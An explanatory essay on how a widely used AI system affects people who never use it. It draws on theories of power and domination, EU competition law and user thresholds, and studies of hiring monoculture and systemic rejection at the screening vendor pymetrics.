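# How a dominant AI system can affect people who never use it

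## People who are affected by an AI system without using it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect many people who never use them, much as cars affect people who never drive. *The Abomination of AI*, a series of blog posts by Alan Dix based on a 2026 conference keynote, makes this comparison. Drivers sometimes injure pedestrians, but cars also affect non-drivers more slowly, by changing the layout of towns. Once most customers drive, suburbs sprawl along the roads and shops open at distances that suit drivers. People without cars then become poorer, in a sense, because other people drive. Dix calls this "car poverty". Economists would call it an externality, an effect of an activity on people who take no part in it.

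According to Dix, 84 per cent of the world's population does not have a car, but this figure does not measure how many people cars have made worse off. Someone without a car in a village where hardly anybody drives may still have a shop nearby, while a pensioner without one in an American suburb may depend on lifts to buy food. Similarly, the number of people who do not use an AI system gives little idea of how many it affects, or how badly. The comparison with cars also cannot establish that AI affects people in the same way. Showing that requires tracing particular effects to particular people, which takes some vocabulary.

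### Four positions

Imagine a general-purpose AI model that most of the letting agencies in one city use to rank rental applications. The same model answers questions from the public through a chat window. A person or organisation can stand towards it in four positions:

- A user operates the system. A student asks it to explain a chemistry problem.
- A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or services, as the letting agency does.
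- A decision subject is a person about whom a deployer makes a decision with the system's help, such as a nurse whose application the model ranks fourteenth.
- A bystander is a non-user whom the system affects although no deployer makes a decision about them individually. A family that rents only from private landlords now finds longer queues at viewings, because applicants whom the agencies turned down have started looking there too.

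A non-user is anyone who does not operate the system, whether or not they have heard of it. Bystanders are therefore always non-users, and decision subjects often are. These categories describe how a person deals with a system, and people move between them. A letting agent who types queries into the model all day is a user at work, but she is a decision subject when the model is used to assess her own application for a flat.

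It is much harder for the family to complain than for the nurse, because they have no letter to contest and probably don't know why the queue grew. The nurse has a file, a date and an agency to complain to, even if the complaint achieves nothing.

### Influence as a comparison

A system's influence on a person is the difference between what happens to them given the system's behaviour and what would have happened otherwise. The political scientist Robert Dahl used a similar comparison to explain power in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He described a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he sends them left at a junction where they would otherwise have gone straight on.

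Dahl turned this into a subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that a person responds in a certain way if the actor does something, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if the actor does not. Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.98. When the two probabilities are equal, M is zero and there is no power. M is negative when the action makes the response less likely, as when a son reliably goes swimming if his father asks him to mow the lawn.

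Suppose a self-employed applicant in the imagined city had a 30 per cent chance of getting a flat through an agency within a month when clerks ranked the applications, and has an 18 per cent chance now that the model ranks them. The model's influence on that outcome is minus 12 percentage points. She has never opened the chat window and her rejection letter does not mention a model, but neither fact changes the size of the influence. Someone can also use the system without being influenced by it. For example, a student may spend an hour with it and end up no different than if she had found the same explanation in a textbook, as she otherwise would have.

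Dahl did require some "connection" between the two parties, a word he left undefined, and a cause that comes before its effect. The self-employed applicant is connected to the model through the agency, and the family at the viewings through the agency and then other applicants. To show why timing matters, Dahl described a company president whose every new policy wins immediate compliance. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him beforehand. Similarly, if an agency had already decided to turn away the self-employed and set up the ranking to match, the agency produced the outcome, using the model only to carry it out.

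The definition of influence is broader than Dahl's definition of power because it uses his calculation but drops two of his limits. He confined power to relations among human beings and human groups, which would exclude an AI system as the actor. He also measured power by what the affected party does, whereas the applicant is affected without doing anything differently.

Whether power has to be intended is an old dispute. Dahl stated that M does not depend on what the actor meant to do. In *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin contrasts this with the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. Baldwin's example is the United States Federal Reserve, which raises interest rates to steer the American economy but also causes effects around the world. But Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that to "get"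 someone to do something implies purpose in ordinary English, and that from 1976 Dahl tied his own definition to the actor's preferences. The definition that doesn't require intent is more useful for effects on non-users, because nobody set out to lengthen the queue at the viewings and a definition that required intent would leave the family out.

A harder problem is the word "otherwise". Suppose that, without this model, the agencies would have bought a rival's, and that the rival's would also have left the self-employed applicant with an 18 per cent chance. Measured against the clerks, the model's influence is minus 12 points; measured against the rival, it is zero. Both figures are correct, and a claim about influence that does not name its alternative could mean either. (Formal methods for estimating such differences in real populations come later.)

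### Weight, scope and domain

Minus 12 points describes one outcome for one kind of applicant. Political scientists have a fuller vocabulary, which they usually trace to *Power and Society* (1950) by Harold Lasswell and Abraham Kaplan. Baldwin writes in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that many scholars regard that book as the point where loose talk about power gave way to more exact discussion. Its three most important terms are weight, scope and domain, which Baldwin defines in a later handbook chapter. Weight is how strongly one party affects another, expressed as a probability. Scope is the matter affected. Japan, for example, may have more influence over economic questions than over military ones. Domain is the set of people or states subject to the influence. Dahl, in his paper, called weight "amount" and used "domain" for the resources on which an actor's power rests.

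Suppose the imagined city has 20,000 applicants in one month, 2,000 of them self-employed, and the agencies have the same number of flats to let whoever ranks them. The 240 flats that self-employed applicants lose then go to the other 18,000 applicants, whose chances rise slightly.

| Scope | Domain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a flat through an agency | 2,000 self-employed applicants | From 30% to 18% |
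| Getting a flat through an agency | 18,000 other applicants | From 30% to about 31.3% |
| Receiving a letter in the model's wording | All 20,000 applicants | From 0% to nearly 100% |

The model's average effect on everyone's chance of getting a flat is zero, even though 2,000 people have lost two-fifths of their chance. The model has its greatest weight and widest domain in the wording of letters, which few applicants care about. Reach, the number of people whose outcomes the system changes, has a similar weakness when used alone, because it doesn't measure how much each outcome changed.

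Dahl thought that combining the three into one score required an arbitrary choice. He wrote that he could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Nobody can say which of them has more power until someone decides to treat the two cases as comparable, and that decision depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Similarly, the phrase "the most influential AI system" has no meaning until the speaker specifies the matter and the people.

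### Where an effect comes from

An effect on a renter may come from the model's output, from the choices of its operator (the company that runs the model and sells access to it), or from the general spread of AI. These causes are easy to confuse, particularly when people blame or credit one well-known system for what all AI systems do. One way to separate them is to imagine changing one while the others stay the same.

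To test the effect of the output alone, engineers could correct how the model treats irregular income and leave its price, customers and rules unchanged. If the self-employed applicant's chance returns to 30 per cent, the output caused her loss. The agencies' own habits also matter, since an agency that interviews only the top ten applicants can turn a slightly lower rank into a refusal, while one that reads every file may not.

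The operator's choices can also alter a renter's prospects without changing how any application is ranked. The operator might triple the price, and small agencies might pass the cost on in fees. It might withdraw access from the city or ban the use of the model for housing decisions, and the agencies would then have to bring back their clerks within days.

An effect comes from the general spread of AI if it would remain after the dominant model was removed and its rivals stayed in place. Suppose applicants everywhere use one AI tool or another to write their letters, each applies for far more flats, and agencies receive hundreds of applications for every vacancy. The nurse who writes her own letter faces that competition whichever model the agency uses, and removing one supplier would hardly reduce it. Much of Dix's car example is of this kind, because no single manufacturer caused the shops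 to move.

Dix makes a simpler distinction between what AI does when somebody applies it to a task and how it reshapes society. A person can pick another tool for a task, but everybody lives with the changes to society. The operator's choices need their own category because they fit neither side well. For example, a price rise is not something the model does, and it can hurt renters in a society that AI has barely changed. One source can also strengthen another. An operator that sells access cheaply speeds the spread of AI in general.

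### Power that nobody has used

These effects all result from actions, but an operator may also have a power that it doesn't use. Suppose it could instruct the model to rank applications from members of a tenants' union lower, but never has. Because it hasn't given that instruction, there are no lowered rankings to measure, and the operator's exercised influence on union members is zero.

Some philosophers would still object to their situation. Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a New York University colloquium, defines domination as the power to interfere in another's choices at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. This differs from market dominance, which concerns rivals and customers. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His example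 is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. Pettit says the worker has latitude but lacks liberty, because the freedom to speak depends on the employer's goodwill.

Domination becomes plainly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. Pettit's list of likely examples includes moving home, so the renters' case looks serious by his standard. People can be under another's power without knowing it, and someone who learns of it only afterwards was in a bad position all along. The dominating party, however, must know that it has the power. On this account, an operator that didn't know its model could single out union members would not dominate them until it found out.

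Critics think the definition is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives examples such as a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours and a gifted talker who could talk gullible people out of their savings. If the capacity to interfere is enough, nearly everyone dominates someone. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would therefore count only actual or attempted interference. Gädeke (2019) argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that the capacity view is either far too broad or turns into a view about interference. The most promising reply is that a capacity counts only if its holder could use it without much risk of punishment. On that reading, a housing law with real fines and inspectors who can examine the rankings would reduce the operator's domination of renters, but a public promise of good behaviour would not, since the operator could break it at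 will. This seems the right way to treat the imagined case, because the answer then depends on facts that an outsider can check.

Theorists also disagree about who holds the power in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers whose workloads are assigned by software that can also cut their paid hours or dismiss them, and who have no way to contest the result. Some theorists think these workers are dominated even though no person dominates them. Pettit and his allies reply that only agents dominate, and that they use systems to do it. This reply fits the tenants' union example easily, since a company would have to give the instruction. It fits less well when no one in the company chose the standard that the software applies.

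A power can change what people do even when it isn't used. Workers who have seen their boss dismiss a colleague may obey without being threatened themselves. Similarly, a letting agency that relies on the model might not join a complaint about the operator's prices because it fears losing access. The effect is the difference between what the agency does and what it would do if the operator couldn't cut it off. Renters who have never heard of the operator are affected too, because the agency continues to pass on the prices it didn't challenge through the fees it charges them.

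## Controlling a market compared with mattering to most people

The letting agency had reason to stay silent only if it couldn't easily buy its rankings from someone else. Olesen, a Danish company that ripened and distributed bananas, had this problem with a supplier in 1973. The American company United Brands stopped supplying it with Chiquita bananas after it joined an advertising campaign for Dole, a rival brand. Olesen asked the seven other Chiquita distributors in Denmark and one in Hamburg, but none would sell to it, and it lost a customer that had bought half its bananas.

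The dispute became part of a larger case. In its 1978 judgment, the European Court of Justice set out the test of dominance that EU competition law still uses. A company can be dominant in this sense without being important to most people, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse.

### What counts as a market

A company can only be dominant in a particular market, so competition officials usually begin by defining that market. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) explains how they do this in the EU. They group the products that customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, prices and intended use. They then identify the geographic area in which sellers face similar conditions of competition.

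The court rejected United Brands' argument that its bananas competed with all fresh fruit, which would have made its market share much smaller. Bananas are soft, seedless and in the shops all year, so they meet a constant need among very young, old and sick people. Other fruit noticeably affected their price only in summer. The court also left France, Italy and the United Kingdom out of the market, because their import rules favoured other companies' bananas.

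Officials can test a proposed market by imagining that one company controls all of it and raises the price by a small but lasting amount, normally 5 to 10 per cent. If the rise would be profitable, the proposed market is wide enough. If too many customers would leave, officials add whatever those customers would switch to and repeat the test. Economists call this the SSNIP test, for "small but significant non-transitory increase in price".

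Suppose agencies in the imagined city pay €1 for each application that software ranks, and buy 100,000 rankings a year. Each ranking costs the supplier 40 cents, so its yearly profit is €60,000. If it raised the price to €1.10, it would earn 70 cents on each ranking. If agencies then gave 20,000 applications back to clerks, profit would fall to €56,000, so clerks would belong in the same market as the software. If they gave back only 5,000, profit would rise to €66,500, so ranking software would be a market of its own.

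The European Commission rarely carries out this calculation in full and mostly uses it to organise other evidence. The calculation can also give the wrong answer when a supplier is already dominant. The supplier may already charge so much that any further rise would drive agencies back to clerks, who then look like a substitute only because the software costs too much. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 United States Supreme Court case about wrapping materials. To avoid it, officials can start from the price they would expect under competition. A free chatbot has no price to raise, so officials can instead consider whether its users would leave after a small, lasting fall in quality, as the Commission did with app stores on Android phones.

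All of these tests depend on what customers would do, and non-users are often not customers. The agency chooses whether software or clerks rank applications, and the nurse who applies has no say. The Commission takes a similar problem into account with medicines, which patients take but doctors choose and insurers largely pay for. The nurse is in a weaker position than a patient because she doesn't even use the product. Suppliers could compete fiercely to offer agencies faster and cheaper rankings without competing to treat applicants well.

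### Shares, concentration and dominance

Once officials have defined a market, they can calculate each supplier's share, generally from a year's sales. They can usefully measure sales by value or by number, and the two may give very different results. Suppose one supplier ranks half of the city's applications for 20 cents each, and its rivals rank the other half for €1.80 each. The cheaper supplier has 50 per cent of the market by volume but only 10 per cent by value. Volume is the better guide to how many renters the supplier affects. For free products, officials may count active users, visits, downloads or time spent.

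When measuring market share, the Commission usually counts only sales to outside parties, so a hospital group that builds its own model and uses it only on its own patients may have no market share, however many patients it treats.

A common measure of how concentrated a whole market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

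The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with market shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. Their HHI, the sum of the squared shares, is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market and reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has all of it.

The HHI alone cannot identify a dominant firm. A market in which one firm has 50 per cent and 25 others have 2 per cent each also has an HHI of 2,600 (2,500 + 25 × 4). The largest firm there is 25 times the size of any rival, whereas the two largest firms in the Department's example are equal. The HHI also does not measure how many people a market serves. A monopoly over ranking software has an HHI of 10,000 whether the market is one village or the whole country.

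Under the United Brands test, a company is dominant if it is strong enough to prevent effective competition because it can act largely without regard to its rivals, its customers and ultimately consumers. United Brands had between 40 and 45 per cent of the market, which the court did not consider enough on its own. But that share was several times its nearest competitor's, and its own ships could carry two-thirds of its exports. Distributors could not do without its Chiquita bananas, and newcomers would have needed plantations, transport and expensive advertising. United Brands replied that its banana business had lost money for years. The court held that a company can make losses and still be dominant, and gave more weight to customers continuing to buy more from the most expensive seller.

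European courts normally treat a much larger share, such as 70 to 80 per cent, as evidence of dominance in itself. Being dominant is lawful in the EU, but a company breaks the law if it abuses that position, as United Brands did when it stopped supplying Olesen.

### Dominance without reach, and reach without dominance

A company can meet this test in a very small market, and a company that comes nowhere near it can still affect a great many people. A rough estimate of a system's reach shows why:

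Reach ≈ (people served by deployers × share whose outcome changes) − double counting

This example uses two invented systems in a country of 60 million people. The figures are also invented, and market shares are measured by number of patients. One system helps clinics tune hearing implants, which 200,000 residents have, and holds 95 per cent of that specialist market. The other prepares hospital bills, which 20 million residents receive in a typical year, and holds 25 per cent of its market.

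| | Hearing implants | Hospital billing |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | 95% | 25% |
| Patients in the whole market | 200,000 | 20 million |
| Patients of the system's deployers | 190,000 | 5 million |
| Share whose outcome changes | 30% | 4% |
| Changed outcomes | 57,000 | 200,000 |
| Less patients who appear twice | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| **Reach** | **55,000** | **180,000** |

The billing system has more than three times the reach of the implant system, even though its rivals hold three-quarters of the market and it changes few of the bills it prepares. Its reach is larger because so many people go to hospital.

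The least certain figure in such an estimate is usually the share of people whose outcome changes, because it depends on the alternative chosen for comparison, as the model's influence on the self-employed applicant did. If the true share for bills were below about 1.2 per cent, the implant system would affect more people. Treating everyone in a deployer's files as affected amounts to setting this share at 100 per cent, which here would raise the estimate from 180,000 people to several million.

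The formula also leaves out bystanders. If the billing system raised hospitals' charges and insurers responded by raising everybody's premiums, the effect on healthy people who received no bill would need a separate estimate. A system can also affect many people only slightly, as with the wording of the agencies' letters.

The same country could contain all four combinations of dominance and reach. These examples are also invented:

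| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant** | Implant software with 95% of a specialist market | A system that checks 90% of the country's benefit claims |
| **Not dominant** | A chess tutor with 2% of its market | Billing software with 25% of its market |

Dominance and reach often go together. In a large market, a supplier with a 90 per cent share will probably affect more people than one with 25 per cent. Dominance can also affect people directly, because a supplier that faces little competition can charge deployers more, and they may pass the cost on. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows this in an economic model. But market share is useful for comparing reach only when the markets are of similar size and the systems change a similar proportion of outcomes.

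More competition would not necessarily reduce the number of people AI affects. If ten suppliers each had a tenth of the hospital billing market, the HHI would be only 1,000 and none of them would be dominant, but their software would still prepare every patient's bill.

### Thresholds that count users

Several EU laws apply stricter rules to the largest digital services without requiring proof of dominance. Officials identify these services mainly by their number of users, which is easier to measure than reach.

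The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to this group as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in the group, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026. Roblox, a gaming platform designated the same day, had an estimated 46.6 million.

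The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web, as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall arguing in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it had access to the web. They call the 159.1 million search users "only a slice", since the figure covers one function of the product. If a letting agency bought access to the same model and built it into its own software, the figure would not include the agency's applicants.

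The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) uses the number of users to decide which companies have extra duties, but it doesn't limit those duties to protecting users. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, elections and public security, among other things, and pay for an outside audit every year. Some of those risks fall on non-users. If ChatGPT misled voters, for example, people who have never opened it would still have to live with the election result.

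The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers, which it calls gatekeepers. It covers only certain kinds of service, such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets a threshold for turnover or market value and one of these services has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. The business-user threshold comes closer to measuring deployers, but a letting agency counts as one business user whether it handles 50 applications or 50,000.

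The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a separate threshold for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold uses computing power as a rough guide to a model's capabilities and does not count people. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of registered users and its reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. "Reach" in the Act therefore means availability to businesses, not the number of people whose outcomes a model changes.

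| Law | Main things counted | Non-users outside the count |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | Monthly users of a platform or search engine | Applicants and patients of organisations that build the same model into their own software |
| DMA | End users, business users and the company's financial size | The people whom each business user serves |
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | Computing power used in training; also business users and registered users | People affected by a small model that a few large deployers use |

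Suppose the hospital billing system has no public users, its only business users are 60 hospital groups, and its training took far less computation than the AI Act's threshold. It would meet none of the numerical thresholds in the table, but it would still change 180,000 people's bills a year. A chatbot that recommended films to 50 million people a month could qualify under the DSA if it also searched the web, even if most of those people would have watched the same films anyway.

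User counts are still practical because companies can calculate them from their own records, and officials can apply a fixed threshold without first working out what would have happened to millions of people otherwise. Other parts of the AI Act avoid the problem by regulating certain uses, such as selecting job applicants, regardless of how many users a system has. A regulator concerned about hospital bills would probably do better to ask how many patients each deployer treats than to lower the user threshold.

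### Whether any AI system is dominant in late 2026

ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users amount to roughly 35 per cent of the EU's population of about 450 million. That is a share of the population, whereas a market share would compare ChatGPT with competing services. User counts can be a poor basis for that comparison because the same person may use several services. If two chatbots had exactly the same users, each would have 100 per cent of them, and the counts would not show that either was dominant. Time spent or the number of questions asked would distinguish them better.

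The designation is not a finding of dominance or, as Search Engine Journal points out, of wrongdoing. The label "search engine" also doesn't place ChatGPT in the same market as Google, because the European Commission states that market definitions from other fields of law are not decisive in competition cases.

Whether ChatGPT is dominant could depend on which market it is placed in. In general web search, the Commission ordered Google in July 2026, under the DMA, to share search data with rivals, and chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive it. That decision fits poorly with the idea that chatbots already dominate search. ChatGPT could more plausibly be dominant in a narrower market for consumer chatbots, but establishing that would require comparable figures for its rivals and evidence about how readily people switch. The market that matters most to the letting agency and its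 applicants is the one for models that businesses build into their own products, and the number of people who use ChatGPT to search the web is of little help in assessing dominance there.

Athey and Scott Morton describe concentration among the companies that provide foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, and note that many applications depend on just a few of them. A market can be concentrated among several strong suppliers without any one of them being dominant, as the Department of Justice's four-firm example shows. Athey and Scott Morton use the word "dominance" for Nvidia's position in advanced chips, but this describes the supply of hardware and cannot show that any AI model is dominant.

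The evidence therefore strongly supports calling ChatGPT widely used, but doesn't prove that it is dominant. The Commission normally measures market shares over a year, but it can use shorter periods or projections when technology is changing a market. For AI models, a yearly average could hide a change of leader. A better test score would be weak evidence of dominance if customers could move to the next leader within weeks. Stronger evidence would be customers staying with one supplier after rivals offered something better or cheaper, as banana distributors did with United Brands.

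## Decisions that institutions make about people with the system's help

When someone applies for a job, a loan or a flat, a score from a company she has never dealt with may determine the outcome. This company, the vendor, builds a model and sells its results to the deployer, which is the employer, bank or letting agency. The applicant usually hears only from the deployer. Her chances depend on the model, the vendor's business rules and how the deployer uses the score.

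### From the vendor to the applicant

Pymetrics, which screened job applicants for large employers, is an unusually well-documented example. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe its process in four steps:

1. A person applied for a job, and the employer sent her to the pymetrics platform.
2. She played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks.
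3. A model turned her results into a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.
4. The employer chose whom to interview or hire, and typically rejected the people pymetrics had not recommended.

Pymetrics trained each model by comparing the game results of at least 50 people who already held the job, chosen by the employer, with random profiles from its database. If the employer picked unusually cautious staff, the model might give lower scores to applicants who took risks. Pymetrics also had a policy of reusing an applicant's results for any other client she applied to within 330 days, so one bad session could count against her with several employers for most of a year.

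These applicants knew that somebody was testing them because they played the vendor's games, but they didn't run the model, so they were decision subjects rather than users. People who apply for credit may have no contact with the vendor. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, the vendor was SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as others in the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her.

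OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score either, because it had never received those factors or weights.

Small purchases can depend on such scores too. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. CK had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good.

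How much a score matters to someone depends on how many opportunities it affects and how strictly it limits access to them. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's term "bottleneck" for a decision point that governs access to later opportunities, and they count tenant screening as one on the way to housing. A bottleneck is severe when it is both pervasive, meaning it affects many people and opportunities, and strict, meaning it works as a bar rather than a mild preference. In the imagined city, private landlords who don't use the ranking make the bottleneck less pervasive, and agencies that read every file make it less strict, so either can help the nurse without any change to the model.

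### Rejection by every employer

If ten employers buy their applicant scores from one vendor, ten rejections may be closer to one opinion repeated than to ten separate opinions. This is the main worry about monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related systems. Bommasani and colleagues call the result "systemic rejection," meaning that a person is rejected from every position she applies for.

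The researchers obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications on average. The researchers don't know what each recruiter did, but they count each of these applications as a rejection because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read them all.

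About 84 per cent of the applicants applied for only one pymetrics position, which leaves over 500,000 people who applied for several. For a group of N people who each applied to k positions, the observed rate of systemic rejection is:

P(observed) = number of people rejected at all k positions ÷ N

Some people would fail everywhere by bad luck even if employers decided independently, so the researchers needed a baseline. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the chance of failing at all k positions independently is:

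P(baseline) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The baseline comes from the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes when independent trials have different odds. Suppose three positions recommend 50, 60 and 70 per cent of applicants. The baseline chance that all three reject an applicant is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Applicants applied to different sets of positions, so the researchers calculated a baseline for each person's set and averaged the results.

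The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent (about 3,600) received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8 per cent of applicants, about 3 per cent would have received none. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4 per cent of them (about 21) received no recommendation, compared with roughly 0.02 per cent on the same assumption. Both comparisons are rough, because the researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate.

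For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues turned to an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Some of these companies probably used screening software, but not all from one vendor. The researchers treated applications with the same name, race, gender and other listed traits as coming from one person, and counted the absence of a callback as a rejection. The baseline fitted this data well:

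| Applications sent | Invented applicants | Rejected everywhere, if independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The researchers suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may therefore be specific to screening by one vendor. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which real applicants are not.

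Suppose half of all applicants have an 80 per cent chance of being accepted by any employer, the other half have a 20 per cent chance, and every employer decides independently. The average rejection rate is 50 per cent, so the baseline for four applications is about 6 per cent. The true rate of systemic rejection would be about 21 per cent, because all four employers would often reject applicants from the weaker half. This gap would appear even if the employers had no vendor in common. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so their study shows that rejections at pymetrics fell repeatedly on the same people, but not how much of this came from sharing a vendor.

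Some applicants must have failed at two employers because both used the same model. This was true of 42 pairs of employers, and an applicant who failed at one was bound to fail at the other with the same game results. But very few people applied to both employers in such a pair. The reuse of game results probably affected more people, since different models that gave similar weight to the same traits would produce similar decisions.

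The researchers also tested whether unlucky applicants could have done better by applying elsewhere. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which gave usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful got 52 recommendations, though a recommendation secured only a recruiter's attention. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that shared at least one real applicant with those she had actually faced, 145 on average, and drew models at random from that set. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

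Averages across employers can also hide who loses, as the zero average effect on renters did. American guidelines treat a hiring gap as grounds for investigation, though not as proof that an employer broke the law, when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent from white applicants, which passes this test. But 10.6 per cent of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions failed, and those positions received about 15 per cent of Asian applicants' applications. About 60 per cent of all applicants did not report their race.

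Pymetrics didn't need to dominate the market for screening software for this to happen, and a market with many vendors wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Vendors that train on the same data or build on the same underlying model may reject the same people, so low market concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), would be poor evidence that applicants get independent chances. High concentration would also be poor evidence that they don't, because one vendor could sell models that reject different people.

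### Whether a shared system leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry rests on a mistake. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. When the first employer hires the top person on a shared list, that person leaves the pool and the next employer hires the runner-up, so someone rejected by the first employer can still be hired by the second.

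Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways, and C goes jobless in the two that put C last. If all six rankings are equally likely, C has a one in three chance of going jobless.

If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C goes jobless in two situations:

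- Firm 1 puts A first (2 of its 6 rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (3 of its 6), which gives 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which gives another 6 pairs.

The total is 12 out of 36, again one in three. Sharing an algorithm can change which candidate loses, but one candidate always does.

The same reasoning applies to whole groups of people if nothing is known about the algorithms. Knowing more about them can favor either sharing one algorithm or using several. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to shut out a whole group, while using several might let someone from each group through. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot shut out a whole group, but several different ones still could by accident.

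The argument holds well for the imagined city, where the agencies have a fixed number of flats and the ranking left no more people without one than the clerks did. But the self-employed could still object that most agencies in town now turn down the same people.

It also fits the hiring study better than it first seems to. Bommasani and colleagues counted recommendations rather than jobs. If the 156 employers filled all their vacancies, each job that a systemically rejected applicant missed went to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan set aside screening before human review because they think getting past it is worth little to someone who isn't hired. They compare rejected applicants to a sports team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance of the title when the season began. They grant, though, that an interview may give an unsuccessful applicant confidence and practice.

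A bigger difficulty for Hedden and Raghavan is that the same people may lose again and again, and being out of work for two years is much more harmful than being out of work for one month. Bommasani and colleagues point to research linking long unemployment to worse health and fewer later interviews. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also fail the same person repeatedly. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B goes jobless. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B goes jobless again. The example proves that this can happen, but not how often it does. Measuring that would take records that follow people across employers and years.

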